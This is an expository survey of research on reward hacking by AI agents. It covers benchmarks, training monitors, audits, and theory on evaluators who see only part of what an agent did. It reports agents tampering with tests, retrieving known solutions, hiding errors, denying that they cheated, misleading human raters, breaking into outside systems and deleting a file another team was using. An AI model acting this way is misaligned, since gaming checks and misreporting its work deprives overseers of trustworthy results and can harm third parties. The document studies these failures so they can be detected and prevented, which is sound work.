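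The boat that circled in a harbour collecting points is the usual early example. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simple learning algorithms found such behaviours more or less by accident, and training reinforced them because they scored well. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examined what happens when the faulty reward stays the same and the agent becomes more capable. In one simulation, the agent drove a car that had to join a busy motorway. Its reward was the average speed of the traffic, but the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small neural networks merged as intended. Agents with larger networks stopped before the motorway, because merging slows down the many cars already on it. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never arrived.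 The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so tests on the smaller agents would have given no warning.

### Software tests that miss the intent

Developers of coding agents widely regard test results as the most reliable reward they have. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes in detail how that reward goes wrong. The team builds training tasks from real repairs to public software projects. Each task consists of the software before the repair, a description of the problem, and the tests that came with the repair. The team keeps a task only if the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

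Even so, the tests may accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one, as in the earlier bug-fixing examples. Some task descriptions are only a few words long or refer to private discussions the agent cannot read. Some tests check a function unrelated to the description, and others pass only if the agent reproduces the original programmer's spelling mistake.

To find these faults, the team built an AI judge that explores the software and reads the tests. It did well at recognising clear descriptions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 95 out of 100 against human labels. Recognising whether the tests matched the description was harder, with a best score of 81, because the judge has to infer from the code what the tests cover. Faulty tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved. Developers who read a low success rate on such tasks as a lack of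 ability would therefore be misled, because it is partly due to faults in the tasks.

Good tests are also limited because they examine only the finished software. The team therefore had an automated reviewer check everything a Qwen model did on its training tasks for seven kinds of behaviour that can earn a pass without doing the intended work. The model passed the tests in 60% of all runs.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
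|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's stored history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the repair too closely to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the repair to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

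Agents passed less often than average when they showed any of the first five behaviours. The team attributes this to its earlier precautions, such as deleting later changes from the stored histories. Agents may also resort to these behaviours mainly on tasks they are already failing, in which case the low pass rates would be weak evidence of whether the behaviours work. Agents rarely retrieved the finished solution, but their pass rate was much higher when they did. Repairing the tests would not prevent them from retrieving it.

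The team then trained a model with a monitor that recorded its commands, its network access and the files it opened or changed. They reduced the reward for any run that matched a suspicious pattern, such as searching for the original repair. An AI reviewer periodically checked recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list of suspicious patterns.

Averaged across three versions of SWE-bench, the collection of bug-fixing problems described earlier, the model trained without the monitor passed the tests with a hacked solution on 28.57% of tasks, compared with 0.56% for the model trained with it. Training with the monitor raised the rate of clean solutions, which pass without triggering the monitor, from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary benchmark score counts both kinds of pass, and was about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it. A developer who looked only at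 test results would therefore have chosen the model trained without the monitor. In the unmonitored run, the clean rate also fell sharply late in training while the ordinary score could stay high, as Goodhart's law predicts.

These figures may be somewhat inaccurate, because "hacked" means flagged by the same monitor that was used to penalise runs in training. A shortcut that the monitor did not recognise would count as clean, and a run could be flagged even if the agent went on to write the repair itself. The improvement is large enough that much of it is probably real, but measuring how much would require an independent review of the same runs.

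### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Somebody usually has to judge whether an agent cheated, and that judgement can be wrong. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the test contradict the instruction. For instance, the instruction might ask for a list of names in alphabetical order, while the altered test expects them in reverse. An agent that follows the instruction fails the test, so any agent that passes has cheated. The right response is to stop and report the conflict.

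According to NIST, the US standards agency, some leading models cheated in most cases. Newer models do no better. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reran the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and found that each hacked between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks.

The same four models hacked at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). This benchmark puts ordinary programming problems in an environment where models can easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. The important difference seems to be that EvilGenie's problems have honest solutions, which capable models can often find, whereas an agent given a problem with no honest solution can pass only by cheating.

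An agent that passes a test on ImpossibleBench has given the test priority over the instruction and carried on when it should have asked. High pass rates don't necessarily mean that the agents set out to deceive anyone, because a programmer whose instructions conflict with the tests might reasonably take the tests as the more exact statement of what the customer wants.

An agent's behaviour may depend a good deal on how freely it can ask for help. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven repair tasks derived from ImpossibleBench. The agents could ask for clarification, refer the matter to a human, refuse or stop, and they were instructed not to change the tests. In 46 valid runs without further pressure, none of them edited a protected test. Zhang then added a message falsely claiming that somebody had authorised the edit. Sol edited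 the tests in two of seven runs when it had convenient editing tools, and in none of seven when editing took more effort. Fable never edited them.

These results conflict less with the high ImpossibleBench rates than they seem to. Zhang counted only edits to the protected tests, but an agent can also pass a contradictory test by writing special cases into its own program. The study is also small, with as few as two valid runs for some combinations of model and setting. Still, it suggests that current agents respect an explicit boundary fairly well when stopping is an accepted outcome.

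### Does it help to tell agents not to cheat?

Two related benchmarks plant opportunities to cheat and automatically record whether an agent takes them. The first, from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), uses text games. In one, an agent playing a word-guessing game can also look through a set of files, one of which contains the answer. Instructions to follow the rules lowered the hack rate in all five models tested, and an explicit ban on hacking lowered it further, though not to zero. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and two of them hacked slightly less.

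*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same method to 89 practical computing tasks. The researchers placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests where the agent could find it, as if someone had left it there by mistake, and varied how much the instructions revealed about the problem. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read that folder |
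|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more with it. In one run, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving. The rate came close to zero only when designers described the leak, but designers who know about a leak could simply close it, so Roth and colleagues treat the general warning as the realistic case. GLM-5.2 found a loophole even in the strictest instruction, reasoning that a ban on reading the files did not cover running them.

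The hacking rates for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them, so an agent that opened them may not have broken any rule it was given. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack despite the disclosure. It also detects only the planted hacks, so total hacking could be higher than these rates.

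In both benchmarks, agents hacked more on harder tasks. In the Terminal Bench runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so agents did not necessarily wait until they were stuck.

An earlier test found even less benefit from instructions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models exploited faults in the scoring code of METR's tasks, yet disavowed cheating when asked about it. Rogero reproduces results showing hacking in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The models evidently had some idea of what users wanted, so better information about the intent could not have fully solved the problem.

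### What cheating does to measured ability

Developers and governments use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, and a model that finds the answers makes the results unreliable. The developer of the coding tool Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the auditor judged the model to have retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful runs. When another evaluator, Scale AI, blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15%, according to NIST.

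When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs where it cheated. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly. Leaving them out bases the score only on the tasks where the model happened not to cheat, which are probably the easier ones. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

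More careful checking can reduce the uncertainty, but it takes time. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. The models' own accounts are of limited help with this. When the institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

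### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. On ImpossibleBench they generally did, except for Claude models, and Cursor's review found the same general trend, except for GPT models. On SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated systems without going beyond set limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models' rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

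Training seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. Hack rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with the style of training that followed the initial text-prediction stage. In a comparison of R1-Zero with a sibling model, DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning was associated with more hacking. AISI likewise concludes that a developer's training techniques, including those meant to make a model behave well, matter a great deal, as well as capability.

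In the most recent comparison, from December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and found a similar pattern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, so at least some of the newest models rarely cheat on this test.

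Gray Swan, however, uses a broad definition of hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That is a harmful way to meet a target, but quite different from looking up a test answer, so rates from this tracker can't be compared with those from SWE-bench or AISI.

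The ranking of models by how often they hack also changes from one benchmark to the next. Roth and colleagues ran four models on both Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and ImpossibleBench, and GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the first and the least on the second. In the text games, Roth, Samanta and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted software bug in 28% of its runs. Models may not have a single tendency to cheat that one number could measure.

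Task difficulty could reconcile some of the findings. If agents cheat more on tasks they find hard, a more capable model should cheat less on a fixed set of tasks, because it finds fewer of them hard. But people give more capable models harder work, and those models can also find exploits that weaker ones would miss. The rate of cheating could therefore fall on an old benchmark but stay level or rise in actual use. A low measured rate may also partly reflect undetected cheating.

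There is better agreement that the exploits are becoming more sophisticated. Rogero describes a progression over 2026 in which agents, blocked from one source of answers, looked for workarounds and then for other sources. In another case, AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Each instance of cheating may therefore do more harm, even if the rate stays the same.

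### Does the habit spread?

Within a single session, one hack tends to lead to others. Roth, Samanta and colleagues had three models play ten word-guessing games in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but after the first hack they almost always hacked again. The paper calls hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that a model that remembers where the answers are can easily win every later game.

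Training can make the tendency to exploit faulty tests more lasting, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Whether the tendency carries over to other tasks seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised from one hacked problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on examples of hacks that would do only minor harm greatly increased its rate of seriously harmful hacks.

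MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that hacking can also lead to misconduct unrelated to test scores. They trained a model on documents describing possible exploits, then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses for its real models. Once the model began to hack the tests, it got worse on all their measures of misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. The baseline was a model trained on the same tasks but discouraged from hacking. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed what remained.

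In the first step of this experiment, the researchers made sure that the model knew about the exploits, which limits what we can infer from it about ordinary training. But the coding tasks were real, and current models evidently find exploits without such help.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model still learns to hack, but this leads to much less misconduct of other kinds. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break rules in general, whereas a model that has permission to use the exploit is still following instructions. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. Dubiński and colleagues report in a 2026 paper he cites that common interventions of this kind can leave the misbehaviour in place but hidden until something in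 the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting also does not fix the faulty tests, which still reward hacks. Its main use is to limit the damage from exploits that developers have not yet found.

Qi and colleagues (August 2026) found misconduct largely confined to situations that looked graded, a narrower pattern than MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. This suggests that their models had learned to pursue a grade rather than to misbehave in general. A study of OpenAI's o3 that Rogero describes fits this interpretation. When researchers gave the model conflicting information about what the user and the grading program preferred, it favoured the grading program, and did so increasingly as training went on. Both findings could be right, since the models differed in their training and some of the tests used by MacDiarmid and colleagues may also have looked graded.

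If Qi and colleagues' finding holds generally, agents misbehave less often in ordinary use than in tests. That would be only partly reassuring, because real work often looks graded too, and an agent pursuing a grade can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit real security flaws, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. They also attacked several other victims. Rogero writes that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

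## Why can training not correct what the evaluator cannot see?

Agents do much of their work out of the evaluator's sight. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs up. She would have objected if she had known about the break-in, but the training algorithm receives only the thumbs up, so it makes the break-in more likely next time. Collecting more ratings from users who see only the reservation would not correct this.

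### Outcomes that look the same

Let $s$ be the outcome of a task, including everything the agent did, and let $O(s)$ be what the evaluator sees of it. Her rating can depend only on what she sees, so the reward has the form $r(O(s))$. For any two outcomes $s$ and $s'$ that look alike,

$$O(s) = O(s') \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(O(s)) = r(O(s'))$$

whatever the function $r$ is. More ratings of the same kind average out the raters' slips and give a more precise estimate of $r$, but the estimate is still the same for both outcomes. A reward model that reads the agent's full log doesn't escape the problem if it learns from people who read only the final report, because their ratings contain no information about the difference.

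Suppose an evaluator sees only an agent's report and gives 1 for a reported success and 0 for a reported failure. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and reports its failures scores 0.6 on average. Another agent succeeds equally often but reports its failures as successes, so it scores 1.0. The second agent is no better at the task, and its users don't know which 40% of its work failed.

The gap of 0.4 is a reward for hiding failures. An honest agent that improved its success rate to 90% would still score lower than an agent that failed every time and hid it. Once an agent hides every failure, its score is 1.0 whatever its success rate, so training no longer rewards it for getting better at the task.

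The evaluator might instead give a mark of $c$ for a reported success and $f$ for an admitted failure. The honest agent then averages $0.6c + 0.4f$, and the other agent, which always reports success, gets $c$. The honest agent scores higher only if $f$ is greater than $c$, but then an agent that always reports failure scores higher still. No marks based on the report alone can make the honest agent the sole top scorer. If the evaluator becomes more suspicious of reported successes, that doesn't help either, because it only lowers $c$.

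The exception is an evaluator who knows exactly how each agent behaves. Such an evaluator would believe the first agent's reports and mark the second agent's down to 0.6, so hiding would gain nothing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this holds generally for an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's policy and how its environment works. They call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator who already knew the policy would have little need to rate its outputs.

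### What an agent learns from partly informed feedback

Lang and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback when the human sees only part of what happened. Their evaluator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability she gives to each possible course of events $s'$ after seeing $O(s)$. She then judges by the expected true value $G$ under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

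The standard method assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If what she sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, then with unlimited comparisons the method learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good things look to her, up to a constant. It then trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator reads the log. If the agent tries to install CUDA normally, the log records success or an error, but the agent can instead add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried and failed to install CUDA with error messages suppressed.

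Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10 more, while a failed attempt loses 5. Suppose that a hidden failure loses 6, that the CUDA installation works half the time, and that the evaluator thinks silence about CUDA is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt.

| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
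| Installs both and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs both and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors because the evaluator gives a logged failure its true value, −4 in total, but gives a run with no logged errors −2 on average. The evaluator in this example is already quite suspicious, but logging errors would score higher only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a missing error message meant a hidden failure.

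That much suspicion also causes a problem. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure would value stopping at −4.4. The agent therefore scores better by attempting the installation with full logging, even though this is actually worth −2.5.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. Compared with a reference policy, the agent looks better to the evaluator, and she overestimates its performance by a larger margin. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent reduces her underestimation but achieves less true value. A doctoral student overjustifies if he spends the whole weekly meeting with his adviser going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

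They also prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy is not the best-looking. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

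The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The best-looking policy therefore has more overestimation or less underestimation.

The theorem does not say how large the effect is, and it concerns a policy that fully maximises apparent value, which real training may not reach. It also assumes an evaluator who weighs the possibilities and chooses by expected value, apart from some random error. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic, since real evaluators are probably worse. (Evidence from human evaluators and deployed agents comes in the next section.)

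### What unlimited data leaves open

Developers could instead build the evaluator's limited view into the learning method. Lang and colleagues examine what developers could learn this way if they knew her beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Developers could then infer, up to a constant, the average value she expects given each thing she might observe. Changing the true values without changing any of these averages would not change her feedback, so no algorithm could detect the change from it.

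In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function could give success with suppressed errors an enormous value and ordinary success a correspondingly low one. It would still fit every comparison perfectly, but an agent trained on it would suppress errors.

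In other cases, the feedback does determine the true values. In a second example, the agent installs a package that by default logs only errors, so a success that logs nothing looks the same as not trying. There is still no ambiguity, because the only change to the values that would leave the feedback the same is one that no sum of step-by-step rewards can produce. If the developers' model of the evaluator's beliefs is slightly wrong in such a case, the values they infer are only slightly wrong too.

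Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method with a simulated evaluator in four cases where the standard method had learned a wrong policy. The corrected method learned the right policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In the fourth case, the agent still hid errors because of ambiguity. The tests were tiny, and using the method in practice would require knowing what each evaluator believes. Nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

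### Asking the model what happened

The agent often has information that the evaluator lacks, so one could try asking it. Dragan says she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't realise that people cared about the house of cards in it. She thinks current models would know, and now worries that developers have no reliable way to extract this knowledge and make it part of what training optimises. She considers asking the model promising, but finds the answers unstable. In one of her examples, a model asked for a yes or no with an explanation refused to make people merely think that they were happy. It agreed when asked for only a yes or no.

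Training a model to answer truthfully runs into the same problem as training it to do the work. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft internally, since it has to model the vault, but its owners see a diamond on the screen.

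The owners therefore train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator reports what the system represents as true. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers as long as people's beliefs are correct, but differ when the camera misleads, which is when the owners need help. If some of the training answers are wrong because the camera misled the people who supplied them, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator.

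This doesn't prove that training would produce a human simulator. Both the human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data, so the result depends on which one the training process finds more easily, and that could be the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that would work even in the worst case. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. If someone solved it, evaluators could ask about whatever they had not seen, and developers would no longer need to model the evaluators' beliefs.

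### How accepted errors can crowd out correct answers

A program that checks answers also misses some errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that passes. The average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, so moving probability from one to the other does not change the reward.

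It might seem that training would then leave the balance between the two alone, but it generally doesn't. In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, and has a separate adjustable parameter for each. Training raises the parameter of each accepted answer in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, which leads to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)\,(p_H - p_G)$$

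Training increases the lead of whichever accepted answer is more common at the start. If that answer is wrong, the reward does not correct it, because both answers receive the same high reward. The factor $1-p$ also shrinks towards zero as the model learns to pass every time, so a model that has settled on wrong but accepted answers keeps giving them.

In a neural network, all answers depend on the same parameters, and reinforcing one changes the others. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that errors make up a growing share of accepted answers exactly when

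$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) \;+\; \frac{p_H}{p}\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term can't be negative, and for given directions it increases with the share of errors, so errors can reinforce themselves. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative enough, it protects the correct answers.

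The number of correct answers can rise even as errors make up a growing share of accepted answers, because the model may be passing more often overall. In simulations that began with two-thirds of answers accepted, the result depended on how many of the accepted answers were initially wrong. With 10% wrong, correctness improved throughout; with 30%, it rose and then fell; and with 50%, it fell from the beginning. The reward increased in all three cases.

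Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on tasks from a set of 1,024, holding out 416 for evaluation. Each task gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint with the last two digits right and at least one mistake in the first ten, so a model can pass by copying it.

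Before reinforcement learning, 69.5% of the model's test answers passed and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds, 99.4% passed and 2.2% were correct. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, as did runs from a different starting mixture.

This experiment shows that the mechanism can nearly eliminate correct answers, but not how often it does so in practice. The researchers had first used examples to teach the model to copy hints, and errors that the evaluator accepted outnumbered correct answers from the start. A model that rarely made such errors might have improved.

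The paper also proves that nobody can reliably detect the problem from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter update. The record would look the same if every accepted answer had been correct. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "accepted error" leaves the record unchanged, so a correction that removes errors under one labelling removes correct answers under the other. A penalty for moving far from the original model limits how much the errors can grow, but it doesn't determine whether correct answers or accepted errors become more common.

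These proofs show that no guarantee can hold for every way of assigning correctness. A monitor can still succeed if it uses outside knowledge of the task. The Qwen Team's monitor, described earlier, did this by looking for commands that people already knew to be shortcuts.

### When audits restore the signal

Another way to bring in outside knowledge is to inspect a few results thoroughly. Suppose an agent that has failed at a task can either admit it or fake a success, and faking gains it $g$ in reward if nobody looks further. An auditor examines a fraction $a$ of reported successes and always finds the truth, and a discovered fake costs the agent a penalty $L$. Faking then changes its expected reward by $g - aL$, so honesty pays if

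$$aL > g$$

In the earlier example, the gain from hiding a failure is 1. If one report in ten is audited, the penalty has to exceed 10 to outweigh that gain. At a penalty of 20, the agent that hides all its failures scores $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 0.2$, below the honest agent's 0.6. Rare audits can therefore be enough if the penalty is large.

Real auditors miss some fakes. If they catch a fake with probability $d$, the condition becomes $adL > g$. When $d$ is one half, the same penalty of 20 only brings the dishonest agent level with the honest one, at 0.6. When $d$ is zero, no penalty can satisfy the condition.

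Auditors may also condemn genuine successes, with some probability $e$. An honest agent then loses $aeL$ on average each time it reports a success. If that loss exceeds $g$, it would do better to claim that it had failed. A suitable penalty must therefore satisfy

$$aeL < g < adL$$

which is possible only if $d$ is greater than $e$. The audit has to condemn fakes more often than it condemns real successes. If it can't tell them apart, a larger penalty or more frequent audits will not help.

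Audits worked well in Moya and colleagues' experiment, where they always revealed the correct label. The researchers used those labels to lower the probability of accepted errors directly, without setting a penalty. After training, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% were correct when they audited a random quarter, which took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. A simpler version of the correction did about equally well by the end of training, so the information from the audits seems to matter more than the exact method.

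The guarantee for partial auditing requires every accepted answer to have some chance of being audited. If auditors never check one kind of work, or make systematic mistakes about it, errors in that work can persist. Very rare audits also make training noisy, because a few large corrections stand in for many unaudited answers. Training also favours fakes that survive an audit, so the detection rate measured at the start may fall as training continues.

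Audits are thus a good remedy when the truth is available at a price. An auditor can look up whose name was on the restaurant reservation yesterday, or rerun an installation with error messages switched on. But for the research plan discussed earlier, on which even experts disagree, $d$ may be only slightly greater than $e$, and paying for more expert reviews won't help much if the reviewers share the same blind spots. (Debate and critique between models, which a later section covers, are attempts to make reviewers better at telling sound work from unsound.)

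### A different reward or a different view

A wrong but checkable objective is easier to repair. In the notation above, $O(s)$ differed between the boat that circled in a harbour and a boat that finished the race, so some function $r$ would have ranked them correctly, and the designers only had to find it. When a failure is hidden, $O(s)$ is the same for the good outcome and the bad one, so every $r$ scores them equally. The designers then need a different $O$ that provides new evidence about what the agent did.

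By this standard, the verifier in the digit experiment was merely misspecified, because all twelve digits were in the answer and a slightly longer program could have checked them. The impossibility results apply only while the verifier stays the same and nobody uses the information visible in the answer.

Repairing a checkable objective can take several attempts, since a new reward function may have faults too, but designers can check whether the agent does what they wanted under each version. With an uncheckable objective, they may never learn that anything needs repair. In the example of the two agents, the one that hides its failures has a perfect score, so an evaluator who sees only the reports would conclude that the honest agent is the one that needs more training.

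## How do AI agents behave on work that is hard to check?

Researchers can tell whether an AI system has fooled an evaluator only if they know the right answer. Controlled experiments on hard-to-check work therefore use questions with known answers and give the evaluators too little time or information to find them. For work with no known answer, such as open-ended research, the evidence is weaker and comes mostly from users' reports and expert reviews.

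### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers had correct answers to the questions, which several people had worked out without a time limit. They could check each program by running it against a set of tests, 34 on average.

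For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

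Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
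|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

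The evaluators had not become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers, correctness did improve, and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through its argument. After training, it defended the wrong answer throughout, and its made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more plausible. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program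 passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Detectors that work on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that become convincing through ordinary training.

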